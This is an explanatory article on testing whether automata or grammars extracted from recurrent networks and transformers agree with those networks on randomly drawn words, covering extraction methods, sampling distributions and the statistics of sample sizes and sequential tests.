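# Checking a symbolic explanation of a neural network on random inputs

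## What does it mean for an explanation to agree with a network?

Checking a symbolic explanation on random inputs tests whether a readable description of a neural network, such as a finite automaton or a grammar, behaves as the network does. The tester draws input sequences at random, runs each one through both the description and the network, and counts how often the outputs match. The networks are mostly recurrent networks and transformers that read a string of symbols and classify it. People can learn very little from reading their weights. Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, want an automaton as well because people can use it to see why the network classifies a sequence as it does, and because formal verification tools can analyse it. Both uses depend on how closely the automaton matches the network.

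### Two functions on the same words

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a word is a finite sequence of symbols from it. The alphabet {0, 1} has infinitely many words, including 1, 10010 and the empty word, which has no symbols. A binary sequence classifier is a function that maps each word to either accept or reject, and its language is the set of words it accepts.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) computes such a function one symbol at a time. It starts with a fixed initial hidden state, which is a vector of numbers, and computes each new state from the previous state and the next symbol. A final component turns the last hidden state into accept or reject. A transformer has no such running state, because its attention mechanism lets every earlier symbol directly affect the output. Viewed from the outside, both networks take a word as input and return accept or reject.

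A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a much simpler function of the same type. It has finitely many states, including one start state and some accepting states. A transition rule gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. The DFA accepts a word if reading it from the start state ends in an accepting state.

*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) uses the language of all binary words that do not contain three 0s in a row, which is a good small example. A DFA for it needs four states. Z0, Z1 and Z2 record how many 0s the word so far ends in, and Dead records that 000 has occurred. The start state is Z0. A 1 leads from Z0, Z1 or Z2 to Z0, while a 0 leads from Z0 to Z1, from Z1 to Z2 and from Z2 to Dead. Nothing leads out of Dead, and every state except Dead accepts. On the word 10010, the DFA passes through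 Z0, Z1, Z2, Z0 and Z1, and accepts. On 100010, it passes through Z0, Z1, Z2 and Dead, stays there for the last two symbols, and rejects.

### Equivalent, close, or merely untested

A counterexample is a word on which the network R and the candidate explanation A give different outputs. The set of counterexamples is the symmetric difference of their two languages, meaning the words that one accepts and the other rejects. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, defines the distance between two languages as the probability that a word drawn from a fixed distribution lies in their symmetric difference. If that distribution is the one used for sampling, the distance is the disagreement rate, and one minus the distance is the agreement rate.

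A verifier can make three claims. Exact equivalence means that the symmetric difference is empty, so A and R match on every word. Approximate agreement means that the symmetric difference has probability at most epsilon, the largest disagreement rate the verifier will tolerate. Passing a test means only that no word drawn so far fell in the symmetric difference.

A clean sample does not by itself establish either of the other two claims. Suppose the network accepts exactly the words without 000, and the candidate explanation is a one-state DFA that accepts every word. The verifier draws words uniformly from the eight binary words of length three. Only 000 is a counterexample, so the true disagreement rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. Five independent draws all miss it with probability (7/8)^5, about 0.51. A verifier who tolerates 5% disagreement and tests five words will therefore see no disagreements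 about half the time, even though the DFA is not equivalent to the network and its true disagreement rate exceeds the tolerance. More draws make this less likely, and the same kind of calculation gives the number of words needed for a stated confidence.

The example also shows that the disagreement rate depends heavily on the sampling distribution. If the verifier draws only words of length two, the rate is exactly zero and no sample, however large, will reveal a difference. At length ten, 520 of the 1,024 words contain 000 and the rate is about 51%. Even a disagreement rate of zero therefore does not establish exact equivalence when the distribution leaves some words out. A single counterexample refutes exact equivalence under any distribution, but it does not refute approximate agreement, because a rare disagreement can turn up early by luck.

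### Where candidate explanations come from

The simplest source of an explanation is a person's guess. The person might train a network on a known language and suppose that the network now computes that language, or look at words the network has accepted and rejected and think of a rule that fits them.

Other explanations are built from the network's hidden states. Omlin and Giles noticed that the hidden states of a trained RNN tend to fall into clusters, and conjectured that the clusters correspond to the states of a DFA. Their procedure divides the output range of each of the N state neurons into q equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden states into q^N cells. It then feeds the network words in order of length and adds a DFA state for each new cell the network enters. It adds a transition wherever a symbol moves the network from one cell to another, and stops when no new cells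 appear. A standard algorithm then reduces the result to the smallest equivalent DFA. Different values of q can give different automata from the same network. If several of them classify the whole training set correctly, Omlin and Giles choose the smallest.

A fixed grid does not scale well. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) tried a grid with only two intervals per dimension on networks with 50 or more hidden values. After 1,000 seconds the method had not produced a complete DFA, and the partial DFAs often had more than 60,000 states. The general idea is still used on small problems. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) builds an automaton by treating the hidden vector after each sequence as a state and merging states whose vectors overlap.

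The third source is L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a DFA from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of query. Weiss and colleagues used a trained RNN as the teacher, as far as they knew for the first time. L* keeps a table of words and their outputs. The rows represent words that lead to states of the automaton being built, and the columns represent suffixes that distinguish those states. L* fills the table using membership queries, each of which runs the network on one word and records the output. When every row has a successor for every symbol, and identical rows have identical successors, the table defines a DFA. An equivalence query then checks whether this DFA matches the network on all words. If it does, L* returns the DFA. Otherwise, the query returns a counterexample, which L* adds to the table before repeating the process.

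On the network in the earlier example, L* starts with the empty word, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so L* first proposes the one-state DFA that accepts everything. A correct equivalence query rejects this DFA and returns a counterexample such as 000. With 000, its prefixes and the suffixes 0 and 00 added, the table has four different rows, and L* next proposes the correct four-state DFA. If the equivalence query had wrongly answered yes the first time, L* would have returned the one-state DFA as its final explanation.

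The explanation can also be a set of rules or a grammar instead of a DFA. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks*, Persia and Ozaki (2022) use a network as the teacher to learn Horn rules, which are if-then rules with a single conclusion. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) extract visibly pushdown grammars, which can describe nested structures that no DFA can, such as balanced brackets of any depth.

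### Why equivalence queries are the hard part

Answering a membership query takes one run of the network. No finite number of these queries can identify the target language, since infinitely many languages fit any finite list of words and outputs. L* therefore needs the equivalence query to determine when to stop. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) state in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* that, given correct answers to equivalence queries, if some DFA accepts the target language, L* returns the smallest such DFA in time polynomial in its number of states, the alphabet size and the length of the longest counterexample.

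We cannot get that answer directly from a neural network. Two DFAs are easy to compare because each has finitely many states, but an RNN's hidden states are vectors of real numbers, and there are too many to list and compare with the states of A. There may also be no DFA that matches the network. Some RNN architectures can count, as Weiss and colleagues point out, and unbounded counting requires infinitely many states. In their 2018 paper, they call the exact comparison of a network with a DFA "likely to be intractable".

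Random sampling substitutes for the missing answer. Angluin described this approach in 1988 for cases where the teacher is a human expert, who can classify examples but cannot be expected to judge a whole hypothesis. The learner draws words from the sampling distribution and compares the outputs. The first mismatch is the counterexample, and if there is none, the learner proceeds as though the answer had been yes. The resulting guarantee is weaker than exact identification. It is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 minus delta, the disagreement rate is at most epsilon. Delta is the largest probability the verifier allows of passing an explanation whose true disagreement rate exceeds epsilon.

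This kind of sampling is a black-box method, which uses only the network's outputs. Mayr, Visca and Yovine, in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the setting as having no access to the network's internal structure or code. A white-box method also reads hidden states or weights. Omlin and Giles's clustering is white-box, and so is Weiss and colleagues' method of answering equivalence queries, which compares A with a coarse automaton built from the RNN's hidden states.

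White-box methods can use more information about the network, but they depend on its architecture. For a transformer, someone first has to decide what counts as a state. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses the activations just before the output layer, while *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first simulates the transformer with an automaton that has continuous states. Da Silva and Yovine avoid this decision. They took an earlier method that searched an RNN's hidden states for counterexamples and replaced the search with random sampling, so that the method would run on any classifier that gives a yes or no.

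### Faithful to the network, or correct for the task

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the network, and correct for the task if it agrees with the language the network was supposed to learn. It cannot be both if the network has learnt something else. Adriaensen and Maene note that when an extracted automaton differs from the target language, either the transformer failed to learn the language or the automaton fails to model the transformer. Only the second failure is a fault in the explanation.

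Weiss and colleagues trained an RNN to recognise simple email addresses. It reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words, but it also accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. A faithful explanation of this network has to accept 25.net too. A person would naturally guess the correct rule for email addresses, but that rule rejects 25.net and so doesn't describe what the network does.

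Adriaensen and Maene produced the opposite combination, an explanation that is faithful to the network but wrong for the task. They trained small transformers on the language of words made up only of 1s, using only accepted words, so the training data contained no 0s. On test words of length 100, which included rejected ones, the transformers' accuracy over the last ten positions was 0.000. Averaged over three runs, the extracted machines matched the transformers' predictions at those positions perfectly. Each machine was the target automaton without the state for words that already contain a 0. It is useless as a description of the language, but it is a very accurate account of what the transformers had learnt, and the missing state shows that the training data lacked rejected words.

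A grammar can also describe the language correctly but be a poor description of the network. Da Silva and Yovine applied an extraction method to a transformer trained on balanced brackets. The method records every unbalanced string as rejected without running the network on it, and it returned exactly the two-rule grammar of balanced brackets. A second version of the method did run the transformer on unbalanced strings, and the transformer accepted them in 9,535 of 12,001 queries. The paper is work in progress, and this figure does not estimate a disagreement rate, because the strings tested depended on how the learning proceeded. But it does show that the grammar and the transformer are not exactly equivalent.

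Error rates on the task put bounds on faithfulness. With two possible outputs, A and R disagree on exactly those words that one of them gets right and the other gets wrong. If A errs on a share a of the words and R on a share r, their disagreement rate is at least the difference between a and r, and at most their sum. Omlin and Giles judged their automata against the source language, and counted it a success that the smallest consistent DFA was more accurate than the network it came from. For networks trained on 1,000 strings, the average error on random strings of length 1,000 was 4.59% for the network and 0.02% for that DFA, so the two must have disagreed on at least about 4.6% of such strings. This disagreement is an improvement if the goal is to recover the grammar, but it is the explanation's error rate if the goal is to predict what the network will do.

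The same gap limits what a proof about the explanation can show about the network. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) extracts register automata, which are finite automata with a few memory cells for data values, and proves that small changes to an input sequence leave the automaton's output unchanged. A remark restricts the theorem to the automaton, so the network's output may still change within the range the proof covers. When the check finds a change that alters the automaton's output, the procedure reports the network as non-robust only if the same change also alters the network's output.

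## How are random words drawn?

No probability distribution gives every word the same chance of being drawn. Infinitely many words can be formed from an alphabet, so equal probabilities would add up to zero if each were zero, and to more than 1 otherwise. Every verifier therefore has to choose a distribution that favours some words over others, and any guarantee applies only to that distribution.

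The statistical guarantee only requires that words be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. But if the verifier cannot determine how probable each word was, nobody can tell which words the guarantee covers.

### Choosing the length first

The simplest procedure fixes a length n and draws each symbol uniformly. If the alphabet has k symbols, every word of length n has probability 1/k^n. Garat, da Silva and Iturbide (2024), in *Analysis, Evaluation and Improvement of Active Regular Inference Algorithms*, used this method with n = 22 in TAYSIR, a 2023 competition in extracting models from neural networks. Their automata passed the sampled check for six of the eleven networks. In the competition, five of those six automata had an error rate of zero and the sixth had an error rate of 0.00001. Length 22 was evidently good enough for those networks, although the sample contained no shorter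 or longer words.

A verifier can instead make all words up to some maximum length equally likely. Most draws are then long, because there are far more long words than short ones. Bichev (2025) points out in *Benchmarking Automata Learning* that each length l needs a weight of k^l, where k is the number of symbols in the alphabet. With two symbols and a maximum length of 22, half of all draws have length 22 and only about one in 4,100 has length 10 or less.

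The usual remedy is to draw a length uniformly, then a word of that length. *MLRegTest* (2023), a benchmark for machine learning of regular languages, has equal numbers of words at each length from 20 to 29 in one test set and from 31 to 50 in another. The minimum is 20 because some of its languages have very few accepted or very few rejected words at shorter lengths. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about short words. If the range includes short words, the sample repeats them often. With lengths from 0 to 22, the binary word 10 comes up about once in 92 draws, and any particular word of length 22 about once in 96 million.

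*MLRegTest* also uses equal numbers of accepted and rejected words. This puts accepted words in the sample even when they are rare, but the verifier has to count the accepted words of each length to know how likely each one was to be drawn.

### Stopping at random

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, let chance decide the length. Before each symbol the verifier stops with probability p, and otherwise adds a symbol, choosing symbol a with probability p(a). A word w made up of the symbols a1 to an has probability

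Pr(w) = p(1 − p)^n × p(a1) × … × p(an).

A random word is built one symbol at a time, with probability p of stopping before each symbol. Its length has mean 1/p − 1 and variance (1 − p)/p². If p is below 1 and every symbol has a positive probability, then every word has a positive probability too, so a disagreement rate of exactly zero would mean that the explanation and the network agree on every word.

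Long words are very rare. With p = 0.1, the mean length is 9, more than half of the words have six symbols or fewer, and one in ten is empty. A word has length 50 or more only if the verifier continues fifty times in a row, which has probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A sample of 1,000 words contains about five of them on average, and a word with 100 or more symbols appears about once in 38,000 draws. If the candidate explanation is wrong on every word of length 50 or more and right on all the others, its true disagreement rate is only about 0.5%, so a verifier who tolerates 1% should pass it.

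Lowering p to 1/51 raises the mean length to 50, and about 37% of words then have at least 50 symbols. The network also processes more than five times as many symbols per word on average.

The table compares the four distributions for a binary alphabet.

| Distribution | Probability of one word of length n | Share of draws with ten symbols or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length 22 | 1/2^22 if n = 22, otherwise 0 | 0% |
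| All words up to length 22 equally likely | 1/8,388,607 | 0.02% |
| Equal share for each length from 0 to 22 | 1/(23 × 2^n) | 48% |
| Stopping probability 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9^n / 2^n | 69% |

The formula doesn't apply to some variants. Bichev changes the stopping probability from one word to the next to get a wider spread of lengths, so the words no longer come from a single distribution. Drawing this probability at random for each word would fix the problem. Garat and colleagues implement a random walk that adds symbols up to a fixed total and returns to the empty word with a small probability at each step. With 3,000 steps and a reset probability of 0.001, one of their settings, the walk restarts only three times on average, so nearly all the steps extend a few very long words. If the verifier compares outputs after every symbol, each word extends the one before it, so the draws aren't independent.

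### Walking through the candidate explanation

A verifier can also draw words by walking randomly through the candidate explanation. If the DFA has a transition for every symbol in every state, a walk that picks transitions uniformly is the same as drawing symbols uniformly. The structure of the DFA affects which words are drawn only after the verifier removes the states from which the DFA can never accept. In the DFA for words without 000, this removes Dead and leaves Z0, Z1 and Z2. The walk can then only read a 1 from Z2, and the DFA accepts every word the walk produces.

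These walks favour words that pass through states with few ways out. If the walk takes four steps and chooses equally among the remaining transitions, 1111 has probability 1/16, because there are two options at each step. The word 0010 has probability 1/8, because its third step is forced. The bias can be much larger. In *Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models* (2006), Denise, Gaudel and colleagues give an example in which a random walk follows one path with probability 0.5 and another with probability about 0.03, although a uniform choice would give each 0.1. They also object that the tester does not know what distribution a walk induces on a very large model. This is less of a problem for a small DFA, since the verifier can calculate a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities along its only path.

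Garat and colleagues have another version that visits every state of the candidate. For each state, it takes a word that leads there and appends random symbols. This over-samples words that begin with one of the chosen prefixes, and the distribution changes whenever the candidate changes.

### Counting paths to sample accepted words uniformly

To make all accepted words of a given length equally likely, the verifier has to look ahead, so it first counts how many words of each length lead from each state to an accepting state. Denise and colleagues trace this method back to Hickey and Cohen. With no symbols left, the count is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other. To get a state's count with m symbols left, the verifier adds up, for every transition out of that state, the next state's count with m − 1 symbols left.

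For words without 000, all three remaining states accept. A 1 always leads to Z0, and a 0 leads from Z0 to Z1 and from Z1 to Z2, so the counts are as follows.

| Symbols left | From Z0 | From Z1 | From Z2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 11 | 7 |

There are thus 13 accepted words of length four. To draw one, the verifier starts at Z0 and chooses each transition in proportion to the count of the state it leads to:

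1. With four symbols left, a 1 leads to Z0 (count 7) and a 0 leads to Z1 (count 6). The verifier picks 1 with probability 7/13 and 0 with probability 6/13. Suppose the draw gives 0.
2. From Z1 with three symbols left, a 1 has probability 4/6 and a 0 has probability 2/6. Suppose it is 0 again.
3. From Z2 with two symbols left, a second count of 2 goes entirely to the transition for 1, because a 0 would lead to Dead. The next symbol must be 1.
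4. From Z0 with one symbol left, each symbol has probability 1/2. Suppose it is 0.

The drawn word is 0010, with probability 6/13 × 2/6 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/13. The intermediate counts also cancel for every other accepted word, so each has probability 1/13. *Control Improvisation* (2017) proves that the draw is uniform for a DFA with a finite language, where the sampler can cover accepted words of all lengths at once.

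The verifier builds the table only once, and the number of arithmetic operations needed to build it or to draw a word grows linearly with the word's length. Path-counting saves a lot of work when accepted words are rare. At length 100, only about one in 3,800 uniformly drawn binary words avoids 000, whereas the path-counting sampler produces such a word on every draw.

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, use a method between a random walk and uniform sampling. They draw a length uniformly, then use the random walk, conditioned on that length, to draw a word. One pass over the DFA does the precomputation for every length up to 500. Words of the same length are still not equally likely. In the example, 0010 would be 1.5 times as likely as 1111.

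If one branch of the candidate DFA accepts a billion words of the chosen length and another accepts ten, path counting will almost never draw a word from the second. It also never draws a word that the DFA rejects. For example, Weiss and colleagues' email network accepted 25.net, which is not a valid email address, so a verifier who sampled only from the correct rule would never draw it. The verifier can sample rejected words as well by swapping the DFA's accepting and rejecting states.

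Khmelnitsky and colleagues sampled both kinds of word from the DFA to check RNNs against 138 specifications. They found 109 errors this way, compared with 94 using a stopping probability. However, they modified the sampler to avoid repeating words, so its draws are not exactly uniform.

### Mutating known words

Uniformly drawn words often look nothing like accepted ones, which makes them easy to reject. Butoi and colleagues generate about half of their rejected examples uniformly and the rest by editing accepted words. They draw the number of edits from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/2, so small numbers are most common. Each edit inserts, replaces or deletes one random symbol. They discard edited words that are still in the language, but a verifier testing whether the explanation agrees with the network can keep them.

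*Representing Formal Languages* (2019) swaps pairs of symbols in an accepted word until the word is no longer accepted. This never produces a rejected word for the language of words with an even number of 1s, because swapping symbols doesn't change the number of 1s. The paper also uses rejected words unrelated to the accepted ones, on the grounds that a model trained only on distant examples can't tell similar words apart, while one trained only on close examples can't classify words unlike those it was trained on. A verifier has a similar reason to use both, because mutating known words almost never produces words far from them.

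The probability of a mutated word is hard to calculate because different edits can give the same result. Inserting a 0 into 1001 at any of three positions gives 10001, but only one insertion gives 10101, so 10001 is three times as likely after a single insertion. The verifier would have to add up the probabilities of all the edit sequences that produce the word, from every starting word. Khmelnitsky and colleagues avoid this in one experiment by building an automaton that accepts every word within a set distance of the known word, and sampling uniformly from the words it accepts. On two simple languages, this took an average of 32.5 seconds per check, compared with 24.0 seconds for random modification.

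### Using held-out data

If people will use the network on a particular kind of input, the verifier can test on real examples of it that were not used in training. The sample then contains typical words in roughly their natural proportions and hardly any malformed or deliberately misleading ones.

The guarantee covers different words depending on how the verifier describes the draw. If the verifier draws repeatedly from a fixed set of N different words, each has probability 1/N and every other word has probability zero. Running all N words is then simpler and gives an exact answer for the set. If the verifier instead treats the data as independent draws from the process that produced it, the guarantee extends to new words from that process, but usually nobody can write down the probabilities of those words.

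Garat and colleagues also tried taking only the lengths from validation data and drawing the symbols uniformly. This gave better results for three TAYSIR networks on which their automata had failed the sampled check. This method keeps the probabilities easy to compute but loses whatever patterns the real words had.

### Random trees for nested languages

For balanced brackets and similar languages, da Silva and Yovine draw random trees instead of words. An opening bracket becomes a node with two children. The left child holds whatever is inside the pair, and the right child is the matching closing bracket, whose single child holds whatever follows. A leaf stands for the empty word. To turn a tree into a word, the verifier reads each node before its children, from left to right.

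A random tree need not follow this pattern. For example, if the right child of an opening bracket is a leaf, the bracket may have no match, so the sample can include unbalanced words that a grammar for balanced brackets could never generate. Several trees can also give the same word. A word's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its trees, so choosing trees uniformly does not make every word equally likely. Da Silva and Yovine sample trees because their learner stores trees, and an unbalanced word does not correspond to a single tree.

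There are infinitely many trees, so this method also needs a depth limit. The experiments used a maximum depth of 8 for comparing grammars and 5 for a transformer. If a lone leaf has depth 0, there are about 1.13 billion bracket trees of depth at most 5, and only 22 of them are the standard encoding of a balanced word. None of those 22 words has brackets nested more than 4 deep. A strictly uniform draw would almost never pick one of these 22 trees, so a verifier who wants to test both balanced and unbalanced words should sample them separately, each from its own fixed distribution.

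## How many agreeing words are needed for a given confidence?

A verifier who tolerates a 1% disagreement rate and accepts at most a 5% chance of passing a worse explanation needs to test 299 random words and find no disagreements. This number holds for a single explanation, fixed before drawing any words, and a network that always gives the same output for the same word.

### When no word disagrees

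Let p be the true disagreement rate. One random word agrees with probability 1 − p, so n independent words all agree with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is greater than epsilon, this is less than (1 − epsilon)^n. The verifier therefore needs an n large enough that

(1 − epsilon)^n ≤ delta.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/delta) / ln(1/(1 − epsilon)). Because 1 − epsilon is never more than e^(−epsilon), a simpler condition is also sufficient:

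n ≥ ln(1/delta) / epsilon.

The simpler condition asks for slightly more words, such as 300 instead of 299. The table uses the exact one.

| Tolerated disagreement rate (epsilon) | delta = 0.05 | delta = 0.01 | delta = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Making delta fifty times smaller, from 0.05 to 0.001, multiplies the number of words needed by only 2.3, while making epsilon ten times smaller multiplies it by about ten. The one-state DFA that passed a five-word test about half the time would pass a 59-word test only about once in 2,600 tries.

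For delta = 0.05, ln(1/delta) is almost exactly 3, so n agreeing words give an upper bound of 3/n on the disagreement rate. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for n above 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small clinical trials. At n = 30 the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%. By n = 300 they differ by less than 0.01 percentage points.

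The verifier should count only the words on which it compared both outputs. Da Silva and Yovine drew 2,000 random trees to compare the grammars that two versions of their method had extracted from the same target, and found no disagreement for any of 18 targets. However, they compared the grammars only on trees that were the standard encoding of a well-formed word. The rule of three would give an upper bound on the disagreement rate of 0.15% if all 2,000 trees had qualified, but about 6% if only 50 had.

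Repeated words count toward the 299. With a stopping probability of 0.1, about 30 of them will be the empty word. The verifier can run the network on the empty word once and reuse the answer, but should still count every occurrence, because the empty word makes up a tenth of the distribution that the guarantee covers.

### Estimating the agreement rate

Some verifiers want to know the agreement rate itself, for example that it is 97%, give or take one percentage point. Epsilon then stands for the margin of error instead of the largest tolerable disagreement rate. Hoeffding's inequality states that the observed rate in n independent draws differs from the true rate by epsilon or more with probability at most 2e^(−2n × epsilon²). The factor of 2 is there because the observed rate can be too high or too low. Setting this probability to at most delta gives

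n ≥ ln(2/delta) / (2 × epsilon²).

For a margin of 0.01 and a delta of 0.05, this is 18,445 words, about 60 times as many as the pass-or-fail test needs.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more words than the pass-or-fail test mostly because its formula divides by epsilon squared. The observed rate varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, and at p = 1/2 a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many words. The pass-or-fail test depends only on the chance of seeing no disagreements, and if the disagreement rate is epsilon, each extra word multiplies that chance by 1 − epsilon. With delta at 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 62 times as many words as the pass-or-fail test at epsilon = 0.01 and about 620 times as many at epsilon = 0.001.

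Hoeffding's inequality also requires more words than necessary. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) call the version for yes-or-no outcomes sound but inefficient, and recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval described below. With that interval, just under 10,000 words give the same margin even if the true rate is 1/2. They also describe a two-step method that uses part of delta for a rough estimate, then calculates how many words are needed for the worst plausible rate. This method saves the most words when disagreements are rare.

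Khmelnitsky and colleagues use the Hoeffding size where a smaller sample would give the same guarantee. Their algorithm tests an RNN against a specification DFA by looking for words that the RNN accepts and the DFA rejects. It draws up to ln(2/gamma)/(2 × epsilon²) words, where gamma is their name for delta, but stops at the first counterexample. The RNN therefore passes only if the sample contains no counterexamples, and ln(1/gamma)/epsilon words would be enough. The paper's proof swaps epsilon and gamma in the sample size, but this doesn't affect the main experiment, which sets both to 0.0005. At those values, the Hoeffding size is about 16.6 million words, compared with 15,202 for a test that allows no disagreements.

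The experiment consisted of 138 checks, each limited to ten minutes. Random testing ran the network on an average of 286,063 words per check, so at most two checks can have reached 16.6 million words. Sixteen checks found no counterexample, and nearly all of those must have run out of time. A sample of at least 15,202 words with no counterexample would still have been enough for the guarantee.

This also affects the paper's speed comparison. Khmelnitsky and colleagues' method combines automaton learning with random tests and uses the smaller formula, plus a term for repeated revisions of the explanation. It took 21 seconds on average, and random testing took 92. If all sixteen unsuccessful checks ran for ten minutes, they account for about three quarters of random testing's total time. At its average speed of roughly 3,100 words a second, random testing would have checked 15,202 words in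 about five seconds. It might have found fewer errors with this smaller sample than the 122 it did find, but it needs far less than the 92-second average to reach the stated guarantee.

### When some words disagree

Suppose the network and the explanation disagree on 3 of 2,000 words, an observed rate of 0.15%. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities to give a range for the true rate, which at 95% confidence is 0.031% to 0.438%. If the true rate were 0.438%, three or fewer disagreements would have a probability of 2.5%. If it were 0.031%, three or more would have that probability.

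In general, if s of n words disagree, the lower end is the delta/2 quantile of the Beta(s, n − s + 1) distribution and the upper end is the 1 − delta/2 quantile of Beta(s + 1, n − s). If s is zero, the lower end is zero. Most statistical software can calculate these quantiles.

Other intervals do much worse on this sample. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 3.2%. The textbook interval, which relies on a normal approximation, runs from −0.02% to 0.32%, which includes impossible negative rates. Budde and colleagues classify this interval as unsound because, for some true rates, it misses the rate more often than its stated confidence allows.

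A verifier who tolerates a 1% disagreement rate should accept an explanation with 3 disagreements in 2,000 words, but a rule that requires no disagreements would reject it. Such a rule limits how often bad explanations pass, but it can also reject many good ones. If the true disagreement rate is 0.1%, a sample of 299 words will still include at least one disagreement about 26% of the time.

The verifier can avoid this by planning a larger sample that allows a few disagreements. With 773 words and up to three disagreements allowed, an explanation with a true disagreement rate of 1% still passes less than 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.1% passes about 99% of the time. The verifier has to choose the sample size and the number of allowed disagreements before seeing any results.

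### Stopping early

A verifier who requires every sampled word to agree can safely stop at the first disagreement, since the remaining words can't change the result. But drawing words until the result is good enough causes problems.

For a tolerance of 1% and a delta of 0.05, a valid test can allow no disagreements in 299 words, at most one in 473, at most two in 628, or at most three in 773. Suppose a verifier starts with the 299-word test and extends the sample to the next size whenever the explanation fails. An explanation with a disagreement rate of 1% then has a 7.6% chance of passing one of the first two tests and a 10.7% chance of passing one of the four, even though each test alone has an error rate below 5%.

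Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers repeatedly test accumulating data. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* reports that a 5% significance test finds a difference between two identical treatments at least once in 14% of trials with five looks at the data, 19% with ten, 37% with a hundred and 53% with a thousand. The rate approaches 100% as the number of looks grows. One remedy is to plan the looks in advance and make each test stricter. Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall error rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

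Using an exact interval doesn't solve the problem. Budde and colleagues warn that it is unsound to recalculate the Clopper-Pearson interval after every draw and stop once it is narrow enough. When disagreements are rare, a sample that happens to contain few of them gives a narrower interval, so this rule tends to stop when the observed rate is too low.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets the verifier check the results after every word. The verifier chooses a good disagreement rate, say 0.1%, and a bad one, say 1%. After each word, the verifier divides the probability of the results so far at the bad rate by their probability at the good rate. Each disagreement multiplies this ratio by 0.01/0.001 = 10, and each agreement multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The explanation passes if the ratio falls to 1/20 and fails if it reaches 20.

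If the explanation agrees with the network on every word, it passes after 332 words, only 33 more than the fixed test needs. One disagreement cancels out about 254 agreements, so an explanation with a single disagreement passes at word 587, unless it has already passed or failed. Two disagreements within the first 179 words make the explanation fail.

Both error rates are at most 5%, however often the verifier checks the ratio. If the true rate is 1%, the expected value of the inverted ratio after the next word always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The inverted ratio starts at 1 and can't be negative, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The same argument with the original ratio covers a true rate of 0.1%. Statisticians now use a general version of this argument, in which the running quantity is called an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) applies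 it to the evaluation of large language models, and rejects a hypothesis once its e-process reaches 1 divided by the permitted error rate.

*SReach* (2014), which presents a verification tool that includes Wald's test, says the test has the smallest average sample size of any sequential test. This holds among tests with the same error rates when the true disagreement rate is one of the two the verifier chose. In the example, the test needs a little over 400 words on average if the true rate is 0.1%. A fixed sample with both error rates below 5% needs 628 words, with up to two disagreements allowed. If the true rate is between 0.1% and 1%, the test can give either answer and may need more words.

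A confidence sequence does the same for estimation. It gives a new interval after each word, and with probability at least 1 − delta, every interval in the sequence contains the true rate. The verifier can therefore stop at any time for any reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967, and shows that these intervals can be less than twice as wide as ordinary ones.

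One of their formulas, scaled to yes-or-no outcomes, gives a margin of

0.85 × √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/delta)) / n).

With delta at 0.05, this margin is 1.56 percentage points after 18,445 words, compared with 1 point from Hoeffding's inequality. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 45,400 words. The extra words can be worthwhile if many checks end early. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) tests early stopping on rankings of language models. In a simulation, stopping each model's evaluation as soon as it was clear whether the model belonged in the top three required 22% of the full evaluation, compared with 84% when all the models had to stop together.

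### What the confidence means

Delta limits the probability that a bad explanation passes the test. If verifiers gave the 299-word test to many explanations with disagreement rates just above 1%, about 5% would pass. Delta doesn't give the probability that a passing explanation is bad, because that also depends on what fraction of the tested explanations were bad.

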